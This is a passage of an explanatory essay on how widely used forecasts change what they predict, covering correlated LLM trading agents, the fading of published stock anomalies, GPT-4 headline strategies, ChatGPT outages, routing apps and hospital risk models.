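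*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, in a simulated betting market. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. ρ was 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies picked the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy answering alone. Ten agents drawn from two different models were equivalent to a little over 2 independent agents.

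Some of this similarity came from training. In one family of models, ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after developers trained the model to favour answers that evaluators preferred. But Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, where models that learned from the same human writing may share more errors than usual.

Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable models trade more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that a linear response to the gap could explain, then correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs. Pairs with higher average scores on general tests of ability had higher correlations, while pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than others. The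 variance floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. That implies a ρ of about 0.5, so even a large number of these models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them. Ross's team also say that what remains after the subtraction includes sensible reactions to price movements or to analysts, so it is not necessarily error. Their result is therefore better evidence that capable models trade alike than that they make the same mistakes.

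### Good and bad information

Whether similar trading does harm depends on what the traders know. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single share whose value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The AI traders could see the price and a noisy estimate of the share's value.

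As the AI traders' share of the market rose, the price followed the value more closely with all three models tested. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 points and was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on any gap. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they all pushed the price toward the value.

In a second experiment, every AI trader read the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. This time, the gap between price and true value widened as the share of AI traders grew. When all the traders were AIs, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. All the AI traders' orders moved the price towards the true value when the comments were harmless and mixed, but only 42% to 68% did when the comments were misleading, depending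 on the model.

The size of this effect depends largely on the size of the lie. Traders who believe a share is worth a quarter less than it is will keep its price about that far below its value, and a 5% lie would presumably have done much less damage. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of shared information from that of bad information, because it had no condition in which different traders read different misleading comments. By the variance formula, separate false reports would have partly cancelled out if some had overstated the share's value and others had understated it, but not if they had all understated it, however many there were.

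### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations can isolate causes well. Chong's team could change only the number of strong agents, and Ross's team only the commentary, so any difference in the results came from that change or from chance. This makes simulations useful evidence that a mechanism can operate and of the direction of its effect.

Simulations with AI agents are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because researchers choose many of the quantities that determine it. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), adding 400 AI agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The figure would have been different with fewer agents or smaller holdings, and nobody knows which settings match a real exchange.

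Comparisons with real data give little reason to trust these simulations. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) compares the results of three language-model simulators with an index of 50 Chinese stocks over the first half of 2025. The correlations between simulated and actual daily returns ranged from 0.20 to 0.26, so the simulations accounted for no more than 7% of the variation in real returns.

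Language models also aren't reliable substitutes for human traders. In a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, buyers and sellers called out prices, and people who repeat the experiment reliably reach an efficient outcome. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language models did not reach one without special preparation. This matters less for predicting a market full of AI agents, which need not behave like people, but people and AI agents both trade on today's exchanges.

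*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is consistent with Ross's results, because agents that ignore one another can still place the same order if they reason in the same way from the same news. Rules that stop traders from copying each other would not prevent these matching orders.

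Most of these simulations also leave out what users do after a loss. Chong's agents could not switch models, but a fund that had lost money for six months probably would. If a model does worse than its rivals once its share passes φ*, some users should leave, which would bring φ back down towards the threshold. In the long run, the model might then stay popular but give its users no advantage, rather than a lasting loss. The speed of this change would depend on how quickly users could tell losses caused by crowding from bad luck, which none of the experiments with the Minority Game or El Farol tested.

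Studying live trading by AI agents could help show how large these effects are, but researchers have hardly begun to measure it. Xia and colleagues found no studies of the combined market impact of many such agents at scale. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that economists have standard measures of herding, but no study it reviewed had applied them to live trading by agents, and none had recorded coordination between agents at different firms. To do so, researchers would need to know which model generated each order.

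## Market returns after a predictor becomes public

Simulations don't show how large these effects are when real money is at stake, but stock market records can partly show this. Since 1973, finance journals have published more than 200 anomalies, which are stock characteristics that have predicted returns. Each paper amounts to a public forecast that stocks with the characteristic will do better than stocks without it. Researchers know when each paper was published, so they can compare returns before and after.

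Researchers usually measure an anomaly with a long–short portfolio. To measure momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, a researcher ranks all shares by their past return each month, buys the top fifth and sells short the bottom fifth. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if their price falls. If the top fifth then rises by 1.4% and the bottom fifth by 0.8%, the portfolio earns the difference, 0.6%. It earns the same if the two groups fall by 1.6% and 2.2%, so movements of the whole market largely cancel out. Finance papers give such small returns in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so 0.6% is 60 basis points.

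The Sharpe ratio compares return with risk. For a long–short portfolio, it is the average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. A portfolio that earns 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.7. If its returns follow a bell curve, it loses money about one year in four. With a Sharpe ratio of 3, it would lose money about one year in 700.

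### From 100 to 74 to 42

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 academic studies and tracked long–short portfolios based on them until 2013. They split each predictor's history at the last month of data in the original study and at the month a journal published the study, on average 56 months later. During the original sample periods, the portfolios earned an average of 58.2 basis points a month, or about 7% a year. Returns were 26% lower between the two dates, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original sample periods.

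If the original return is 100, the average predictor therefore earned 74 between the two dates and 42 after publication. The first drop includes the effect of luck, because researchers try many characteristics and journals publish the ones that worked, so some published returns are partly flukes. Flukes shouldn't persist in new data, so their contribution should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, usually years before publication. Luck therefore can't easily explain the second drop, from 74 to 42. McLean and Pontiff attribute those 32 points to investors who learned about the predictor from the paper and traded on it. They consider 32 a minimum, because trading by investors who read the paper in draft may account for part of the first drop.

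Trading records support this explanation. After publication, trading volume in the shares that the predictors selected was about 19% higher than during the original samples, even after adjusting for the general growth in trading. Short sellers also traded more in line with the papers. During the original samples, they had sold short more of the shares that a predictor classed as overpriced than of those it classed as underpriced, by 0.14% of all shares in issue. That gap roughly tripled after publication. Returns also stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that are expensive or risky to trade, where fewer funds would find it worthwhile to compete.

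McLean and Pontiff reject the hypothesis that the returns disappeared completely as firmly as they reject the hypothesis that the returns did not decline at all. Grossman and Stiglitz's theory would predict a partial decline, because traders stop competing once the remaining profit only just covers their costs.

### Would the returns have faded anyway?

The argument that trading causes the decline depends on how the same predictors would have performed without publication. To estimate this, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, used a computer to form 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without any theory of which ones should matter. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios that had also predicted returns over the years the original study covered. After those years, the published predictors' returns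 averaged 53% of their original level, and the selected ratios' returns averaged 51%.

If publication had caused most of the decay, the unpublished ratios should have kept more of their returns. But publication may have affected the comparison group too. The search found many of the same themes as the journals, such as heavy investment and new share issues, so a fund trading on a published predictor would often have traded shares that an unpublished ratio also selected. Funds could also have run similar searches.

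The result also doesn't mean that the original returns were flukes. Chen and colleagues also looked for the strongest patterns in data from 1963 to 1980. On average, those patterns lost none of their returns between 1981 and 2004, but from 2005 they earned only about 40% as much as in the original period. If the original returns had been due to luck, they would have fallen in 1981, as soon as the period used to find the patterns ended.

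Evidence from earlier decades suggests a cause other than publication. Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts tested 36 accounting anomalies in the years before and after the original samples. Returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60% lower in both periods than in the original samples. Investors in the earlier period could not have acted on papers that had not been written, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the difference to data mining.

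In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) use data from foreign markets to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from that study. They tested 241 anomalies in 39 countries between 1980 and 2015. In the United States, returns were 38% lower after the original samples ended and 62% lower after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figures. None of the other 38 countries showed a reliable decline after publication. In the major foreign markets, the anomalies still earned about two-thirds of their original American returns in the years after the original samples. That would be unlikely if they were flukes in the American data, where researchers had discovered most of them.

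This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that most anomalies are flukes, but it also shows that publication alone isn't enough to remove them, since foreign investors can read the same journals. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investment keep traders from competing away anomalies abroad as they do in the United States. When they looked only at large companies, or at anomalies that had been about equally profitable in American and foreign markets, some of their tests found a decline in major foreign markets, as one would expect if traders go first to the shares that are easiest to trade.

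Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, asked which strategies' returns fall the most after publication. If traders cause the decay, returns should fall most for strategies that a fund can follow cheaply with a lot of money. Among about 60 American strategies, returns did fall more for those that used the shares of larger companies. But company size explained almost none of the difference in decay once they accounted for the year of publication and signs of overfitting, which means fitting a strategy so closely to past data that it captures chance patterns. One such sign was a return that depended heavily on a few shares.

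The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much the strategies' Sharpe ratios fell, and signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Each later year of publication added 5 percentage points to the expected fall. Either overfitting or copying by funds could explain this trend. Later researchers may have had to search harder and so found more flukes, while hedge funds grew and may have copied new papers faster. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed important measures of either cause. For copying, they measured how easily funds could trade each strategy, not how much money funds put into it.

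The studies also disagree about when returns fell. McLean and Pontiff found no fall in the first year after the original samples ended, though any boost from luck in those samples should already have disappeared. Returns were then a little over 20 basis points a month below their original level until two years after publication, and more than 40 below it in the third and fourth years after publication. That looks like investors slowly learning about the papers, but estimates for single years are imprecise, and the gap was back to about 20 in the fifth year. Falck and colleagues found a sharp decline beginning about a year and a half before publication, when drafts were circulating, and thought it might be too fast for traders' money to explain.

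Studies of what institutions bought and sold also conflict. Jacobs and Müller cite two studies, one of them by Paul Calluzzo, Fabio Moneta and Selim Topaloglu, that found sophisticated investors exploiting American anomalies after publication. Jacobs and Müller also cite two in which institutions ignored anomalies or traded in the wrong direction. The results may conflict partly because "institution" covers both hedge funds that look for anomalies and pension funds that don't.

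Estimates of how much of the original return was luck range from 12%, in a study that Jacobs and Müller cite, to the 60% implied by Linnainmaa and Roberts. McLean and Pontiff put the upper limit at 26%. In the United States, traders probably competed away much of the return that wasn't luck, though the evidence doesn't show how many of them learned of the predictor from a journal.

### Cheaper trading after 2005

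*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) updates the record with about 200 published anomalies. The table shows the median anomaly's monthly return in basis points, before trading costs. "Larger companies" are those among the 3,000 largest that together make up 90% of the market's value.

| | Up to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 48 | 19 |
| Larger companies | 26 | 7 |

A return of 7 basis points a month is less than 1% a year. Chen and Welch calculate that trading costs for a typical anomaly would be about 20 basis points a month, even with a fairly small gap between buying and selling prices. That figure covers companies of all sizes. Shares of large companies are cheaper to trade, but even a much lower cost would cancel the 7-basis-point return.

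Chen and Welch's results suggest that a fund manager would gain little by trying to pick individual anomalies that still work. Of the 170 they tested among larger companies, the best earned 66 basis points a month after 2005. But the results varied only slightly more than they would have by chance if none of the anomalies had worked. After correcting for luck, Chen and Welch expect the best anomaly to earn 6 basis points a month, or 13 under a different assumption. They exclude strategies that use machine learning to combine many anomalies or that switch between them over time, some of which seem to have done better.

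The fall from 48 to 19 has several causes. Many of the original samples fell in the earlier period, so luck inflates the 48. By 2006, journals had also published many of the anomalies. Trading had become much cheaper too, because American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001 and computers took over much of the work. Cheaper trading let funds profit from smaller pricing errors, including ones that no paper had described. It seems to have mattered a great deal, since the unpublished ratios also earned less after 2004.

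McLean and Pontiff tried to separate the effect of publication from such general changes by comparing each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month. If cheaper trading lowers returns equally for published and unpublished predictors, this comparison removes its effect. Returns after publication were still 53% below their original level. But their estimates imply that the drop before publication grew from 26 points to 31, while the further drop after publication shrank from 32 points to about 22. Publication seems to have had its own effect, though a smaller one than the sequence of 100, 74 and 42 suggests.

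The two causes probably also reinforce each other. Few traders will act on a paper if trading on it costs more than it earns. Trading was cheaper in 2010 than in 1985, so the same paper would have attracted more traders in 2010 and weakened its own forecast more. This may be part of why returns decayed more for predictors from later papers in the data of Falck and colleagues.

### A strategy that reads headlines

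Language models reduce the effort of reading news. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies, dated from October 2021 to May 2024. They asked it whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. This version of GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data should not have included the share price movements that followed the headlines.

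Some of GPT-4's answers were fairly subtle. When the health insurer Cigna gave up trying to merge with its rival Humana, a commercial news-scoring service rated the headline as favourable for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as unfavourable because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

A portfolio built on GPT-4's answers would have profited from the market's first reaction to overnight news on 93% of days. Only someone who got the news early could have earned that profit, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. Prices then kept drifting in the same direction for about two days, most strongly among small companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang tested a strategy that bought shares with good headlines at the open, sold short those with bad headlines, and closed both positions at the end of the day. It earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs,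 mostly from bad news. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.97, compared with 0.85 for the median strategy studied by Falck and colleagues in its original sample.

The strategy replaced nearly all its holdings every day, so its profits depended heavily on trading costs. With costs of 5 basis points for each purchase and sale, it would still have more than quadrupled an investor's money over the whole period, but at 20 basis points it would have made no profit.

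The Sharpe ratio fell in every period. The standard errors in the table are approximated as 1/√T, where T is the number of years over which the Sharpe ratio was measured.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Standard error | Available to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | ChatGPT from the end of November |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | ChatGPT, and GPT-4 from March |
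| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | Both |

Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory predicts such a decline in the Sharpe ratio, because investors who act on the same reading of the news compete away the drift. Monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to more than 1.5 billion by the end of 2023. But Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence only suggestive, because they could not test the effect of adoption directly and market conditions changed over the same period. Almost any measure that rose steadily between 2021 and 2024 would match the decline about as well.

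The timing gives further reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the fall. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was unavailable for most of that time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so nobody could have traded on its answers in the first half of the period. The early Sharpe ratios reflect how slowly investors reacted to news. Something other than ChatGPT must have made them react faster in 2022, unless the first figure was a fluke, which is quite possible because it covers only three months. The fall from 2022 to early 2024, the part that ChatGPT could best explain, is only about 1.3 standard errors.

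GPT-4 might also have done well in the early months because its training data included some text from late 2021. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked for this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the period, which is the opposite of what leaked information would produce.

*Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports a similar decline for TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts series of numbers such as daily prices. Its Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The researchers retrained it every week on the latest 12 months of data, so the decline was not simply due to the model becoming outdated. The paper attributes the decline to the market absorbing the model's signals, but the Sharpe ratio did not change abruptly when either the first or the second version of TimesFM came out. If traders using the model had caused the decline, it would probably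 have sped up once they had access to it. The decline may instead have come from traders using other models that find the same patterns. Meng and Chen describe this situation in their half-life model, but a falling Sharpe ratio can't confirm that it occurred.

### When investors lose access to ChatGPT

Unexpected outages are a better test of how AI affects trading, because everyone loses the tool at once for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT went down. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong, 2026), a Singapore Management University article about the study, reports eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. They lasted about two hours on average, and volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall began about half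 an hour into an outage and was larger for companies with fresh news, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT more to interpret news than to place orders.

During outages, each trade also moved prices less, and returns varied less. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

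Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. The study covered 2,340 companies whose shares are popular with retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves) and compared each outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During the outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6%, and shares moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns accounted for 17.0% of their variation across the market at normal times and 11.4% during outages. Volatility due to market-wide movements fell by 27.5%, while volatility specific to single companies fell by 12.1%.

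Xiaoxue He attributes this to ChatGPT giving many small investors similar opinions at the same time, so their errors no longer average out. Prices also seemed to overshoot when retail investors sold. When ChatGPT was working, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling, then recovered within days. This pattern disappeared during outages, but most estimates of the difference are significant only at the 10% level.

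The study has 1.6 million observations but only 21 outages, so a few unusually quiet afternoons could have strongly influenced the market-wide results. The data also don't show which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it. Some investors may have switched to another chatbot during outages, in which case the study would understate the effect of AI in general.

Both outage studies found that each trade moved prices less when ChatGPT was down. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the absence of well-informed traders, whereas Xiaoxue He attributes it to retail investors going back to buying what others are selling, which steadies prices. Both could be right, since Cheng and colleagues found a larger drop in trading among institutions, and Xiaoxue He looked mainly at retail investors. ChatGPT may help institutions bring new information into prices while leading retail investors to make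 the same mistakes as one another.

When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, analysts there lost access while analysts abroad kept it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian and foreign analysts covering the same companies, so news about those companies can't explain differences between the two groups. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI, according to software that detects machine-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones. This is good evidence that analysts had come to rely on ChatGPT within months of its launch, though it doesn't show whether their forecasts had become more alike.

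University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study that compared companies. After ChatGPT's release, informed trading and trading costs both declined at companies with long, complex official filings, which AI can help investors understand. Cheng and colleagues associate ChatGPT with more informed trading. These findings can both be true, because traders count as informed only if they know more than the rest of the market. People who use a tool like ChatGPT well become informed traders while they are few, but they lose their advantage once everyone uses it.

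Hedge funds that used generative AI had apparently not lost their advantage by early 2025. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) reports that hedge funds that adopted it earned 3% to 5% a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. The researchers used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. Other kinds of investment company did not gain significantly from adopting it. Part of the hedge funds' gain came from their staff's expertise in AI, which would explain why the gain lasted even though anyone could subscribe to ChatGPT.

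None of these studies reports whether an AI forecast stops working as more investors adopt it. An outage shows how AI users affect trading over a couple of hours, but a strategy decays over months or years. A more direct test would apply the GPT-4 strategy to headlines published during outages. If AI users have been competing away its profits, prices should adjust to those headlines more slowly, and the strategy should briefly earn more.

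### August 2007

A crowded strategy can also fail suddenly, which average returns can hide. In the second week of August 2007, many funds that used computer models to run long–short portfolios of American shares lost large sums within a few days. *AI Trading* (2026), a paper on language models as market analysts, cites this "quant meltdown" as a precedent for what could happen if many traders adopt similar AI strategies. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who reconstructed the episode, argued that it probably began when at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere.

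A long–short portfolio protects a fund against a fall in the whole market, but not against trades by other funds that hold the same portfolio. Suppose several funds hold the same positions, and for each $1 of capital, every fund owns $4 of shares and has sold another $4 short. One fund then closes its positions, selling the shares it owns, which pushes their price down by 2%, and buying back the shares it sold short, which pushes their price up by 2%. Every other fund loses 8 cents per dollar of capital on each side, or 16% of its capital in total, even if the market has not moved.

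To get back to $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, the remaining funds have to close 16% of their positions in the same shares, which sets off the selling spiral Stein described. The strategy's average return and Sharpe ratio may look excellent until the first fund sells.

McLean and Pontiff found signs that publication creates this kind of link between portfolios. Before publication, a predictor's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished predictors and were unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, a 1% gain on the published predictors as a group went with a gain of about 0.64% on the newly published one, and the link with unpublished predictors almost disappeared. One explanation they offer is that the same traders trade on all the published predictors, so money flowing into or out of their funds moves the predictors' returns together. A fund that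 spreads its capital over twenty published predictors may therefore face the same few rivals in all twenty.

The companies whose shares fell in August 2007 had not suddenly become less valuable. Prices recovered sharply on Friday 10 August, which helped the funds that still held their positions, but funds forced to sell earlier in the week had already locked in their losses.

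## Forecasts in traffic, medicine, epidemics and economic policy

A central bank that acts well on a good forecast can make the forecast look worthless. Let x be the number of percentage points by which inflation would miss the bank's target if the bank did nothing, and suppose that forecasters predict x perfectly. Let a be the effect of the bank's action. The actual miss is

y = x + a + noise,

where the noise is everything that nobody could have predicted. If the bank offsets the whole predicted miss, a = −x and y is pure noise. The forecasts then have no correlation with inflation, even though the bank could not have stayed so close to its target without them. The bank's actions have no correlation with inflation either, so someone who saw only the figures might conclude that the forecasters and the bank were both wasting their time.

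The table shows the correlation when the bank offsets only part of the predicted miss, or more than all of it. The calculations use an assumed standard deviation of 2 points for x and 1 for the noise.

| Share of the predicted miss that the bank offsets | Correlation between forecast and outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 120% | −0.37 |

A correlation of zero could also mean that the forecasts were random numbers and the bank ignored them. If the bank had fully offset random numbers that varied as much as x, it would have pushed inflation off target, and the correlation would be about −0.67. Judging the forecasts from this record therefore requires knowing how strongly the bank reacted and what its actions achieved.

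Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a prediction affects the person it is about. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, researchers generally can't tell the effect of the prediction from the direct effect of the inputs using data from the model's use. They can separate the two under some conditions, such as when the predictions include some randomness. They may also be able to do so when the model gives only coarse scores, because two nearly identical borrowers can then get different scores.

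### Policy rules, targets and prices

Suppose an economist studies the bank's records, finds that x has never affected inflation, and advises the bank to stop responding to it. Once the bank takes this advice, inflation moves point for point with x. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This argument is now called the Lucas critique. He was concerned mainly with people's expectations. In past data, higher inflation had often accompanied lower unemployment. But if a government accepts higher inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices. The government then gets the inflation without a lasting gain in jobs.

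Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. For example, growth in the money supply may predict future spending well as long as nobody interferes with it. If officials then restrict the deposits that count as money, banks and their customers can move funds into kinds that don't count. Measured money growth slows while spending continues as before, so it no longer predicts spending.

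Market prices are forecasts too, and people often urge bank regulators to treat them as warnings. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows in a theoretical model that prices can lose their information when someone uses them to decide whether to step in. In one example, a board of directors is deciding whether to replace its chief executive. A new one would add $20 to the value of a share, but the board thinks this is worth the upheaval only if the share would otherwise be worth less than $60. Traders know the company's condition and expect the board to act correctly. A badly run company worth $50 a share then trades at $70, because traders count on the replacement. A company worth $70 under its present chief executive also trades at $70, so the board can't tell from the price which kind of company it has.

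The board can still use the price if it has good information of its own. In this example, two companies with the same price differ by $20 in underlying value, so a board whose own estimate is always within $10 of the truth can tell them apart. Bond and colleagues found that a board with somewhat less precise information may misread the price and intervene too often or too rarely. With poor information, it can't carry out the policy it wants. The problem disappears if intervention lowers the value of the security, as when a regulator sells a failing bank's assets cheaply. Bad news then lowers the price both directly and by making intervention more likely, so the price still clearly reflects the underlying value.

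Bond and colleagues credit Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford with noticing a similar problem in monetary policy in 1997. If a central bank relies on private forecasts of inflation and offsets whatever they predict, forecasters who understand this will always predict on-target inflation. Their forecasts then give the bank nothing to respond to, so inflation won't stay on target. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014), a theoretical paper by Bond and Goldstein, adds that a government that learns from prices may weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. The price can then become less informative, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, because fewer people profit from trading on information.

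### Routing apps

In traffic, thousands of drivers react to a forecast, and nobody decides how large their combined reaction should be. Most of the evidence on routing apps comes from simulations. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, explain why experiments on real roads are difficult. A company would see only its own users, could not repeat the same morning with a different adoption share φ, and would need drivers' consent.

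Cornacchia and colleagues instead simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records to estimate where people drive. They got recommended routes from six services run by Bing, Google, Mapbox and TomTom, and raised φ from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Drivers without the app took an imperfect version of the fastest route. The table gives the results for heavy traffic.

| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
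|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of road segments used, from φ = 0% to 100% | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of CO₂ emissions on highways and main roads, at φ = 0% and 100% (TomTom's fastest-route service) | 18%, 36% | 10%, 26% | 26%, 34% |
| φ with the lowest emissions | 70–80% | 60–70% for Bing and Mapbox, higher for the rest | 20–70%, depending on the service |

In Rome, four of the six services eventually led to more CO₂ than if nobody had used them, by up to 9%. In Milan, Google's service and all three of TomTom's still cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues say that the environmental benefits of most services vanish between 60% and 80% adoption, which is too pessimistic for Milan. The cities may differ because the apps moved traffic to major roads that had been fairly empty in Milan but were already busy in Rome.

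Concentrating traffic on fewer roads was not always harmful. On an artificial grid where all the cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as φ rose. They levelled off only when the researchers added a second stream of cars that crossed the first.

Having several competing apps gave little protection. On average, the routes that two services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 76%, and mixing services in one simulation led to similar results. In the bridge example, three small apps with the same forecast likewise caused the same jam as one large app. TomTom's "eco" service, which accounts for each driver's fuel use, showed the same pattern.

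Unlike real apps, the simulated ones planned routes from typical traffic for the time of day, so they couldn't divert anyone from a jam that the apps had just caused. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that feedback between apps and drivers would worsen the concentration, but live rerouting could also relieve it.

Residents' complaints about routing apps are usually about traffic on side streets, and a model of Los Angeles supports them. Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, calculated how traffic would divide between roads as more drivers used an app. In their model, the total distance driven generally fell, but the share of drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rose sharply. Those roads normally carry few cars, so even a small diversion from a freeway is a large increase in their traffic.

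The Italian simulations found a shift towards main roads instead. The direction of the shift probably depends on what drivers do without an app. In Cornacchia's simulations, drivers without one chose routes with a lot of randomness, which scattered them over small roads, so the app concentrated them on main roads. Where drivers would otherwise sit in a jam on the freeway, an app can relieve the jam only by sending some of them onto other roads.

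Most drivers care about travel time rather than fuel or distance. Cornacchia and colleagues cite Google's simulation of its own routing in Salt Lake City, in which travel time fell by an average of 6.5%. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes a less favourable mechanism. In its simulation of a choice between two routes, a growing share of traffic took the faster but lower-capacity route as φ rose.

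Outdated travel information can make congestion worse. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) simulated a road network in which some drivers saw outdated travel times and the rest picked routes at random. When the delay was long, the network could carry more traffic before jamming if only some drivers had the information, because the random drivers offset the others' overreaction. But if too few drivers had it, the network jammed at lower traffic levels than if everyone did. Showing drivers an average of recent travel times also prevented jams, much as averaging past queues steadied the passport office's forecasts.

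### Risk scores in hospitals

Doctors who receive a warning about a patient try to prevent the predicted outcome. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

Suppose a model flags 200 patients a year whose risk of death is 40%, and that extra care halves this risk. With the extra care, 40 of them die instead of 80. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, the model will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. A hospital that reserves extra care for patients with a risk above 30% will then stop giving it to them, and 80 of the next 200 will die. The following year's retraining puts the estimate back at 40%. The predictions alternate as the passport office's did, with 40 more deaths in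 each year without the extra care. Lenert and colleagues therefore warn that refitting the model may not be the best response to its apparent decline.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from hospitals in Boston and New York. They trained a model to predict deaths, then altered the later records as if doctors had used it. A fixed share of the deaths it had correctly predicted became survivals. They also assumed doctors would neglect 1% of the patients the model had correctly classed as safe, and recorded those patients as dead. They then retrained the model and set its alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

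Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, retraining the model once cut its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm, from 44% to 27%. False alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the study's published version, specificity fell by between 9% and 39% of its original value after one retraining.

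The assumed neglect may account for much of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. At the starting specificity, the model correctly flags 90 of those deaths and correctly clears 396 survivors. Preventing 5% of the flagged deaths changes four or five records from death to survival, and neglecting 1% of the cleared patients changes about four from survival to death. The neglected patients had looked healthy, so a retrained model that still has to catch 90% of deaths must also flag many other patients who look healthy. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

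Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and to 41% when they prevented 50%. The additional fall was surprisingly small, which also suggests that prevention was not the only cause.

Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues let doctors use a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the kidney injuries that the first model had correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

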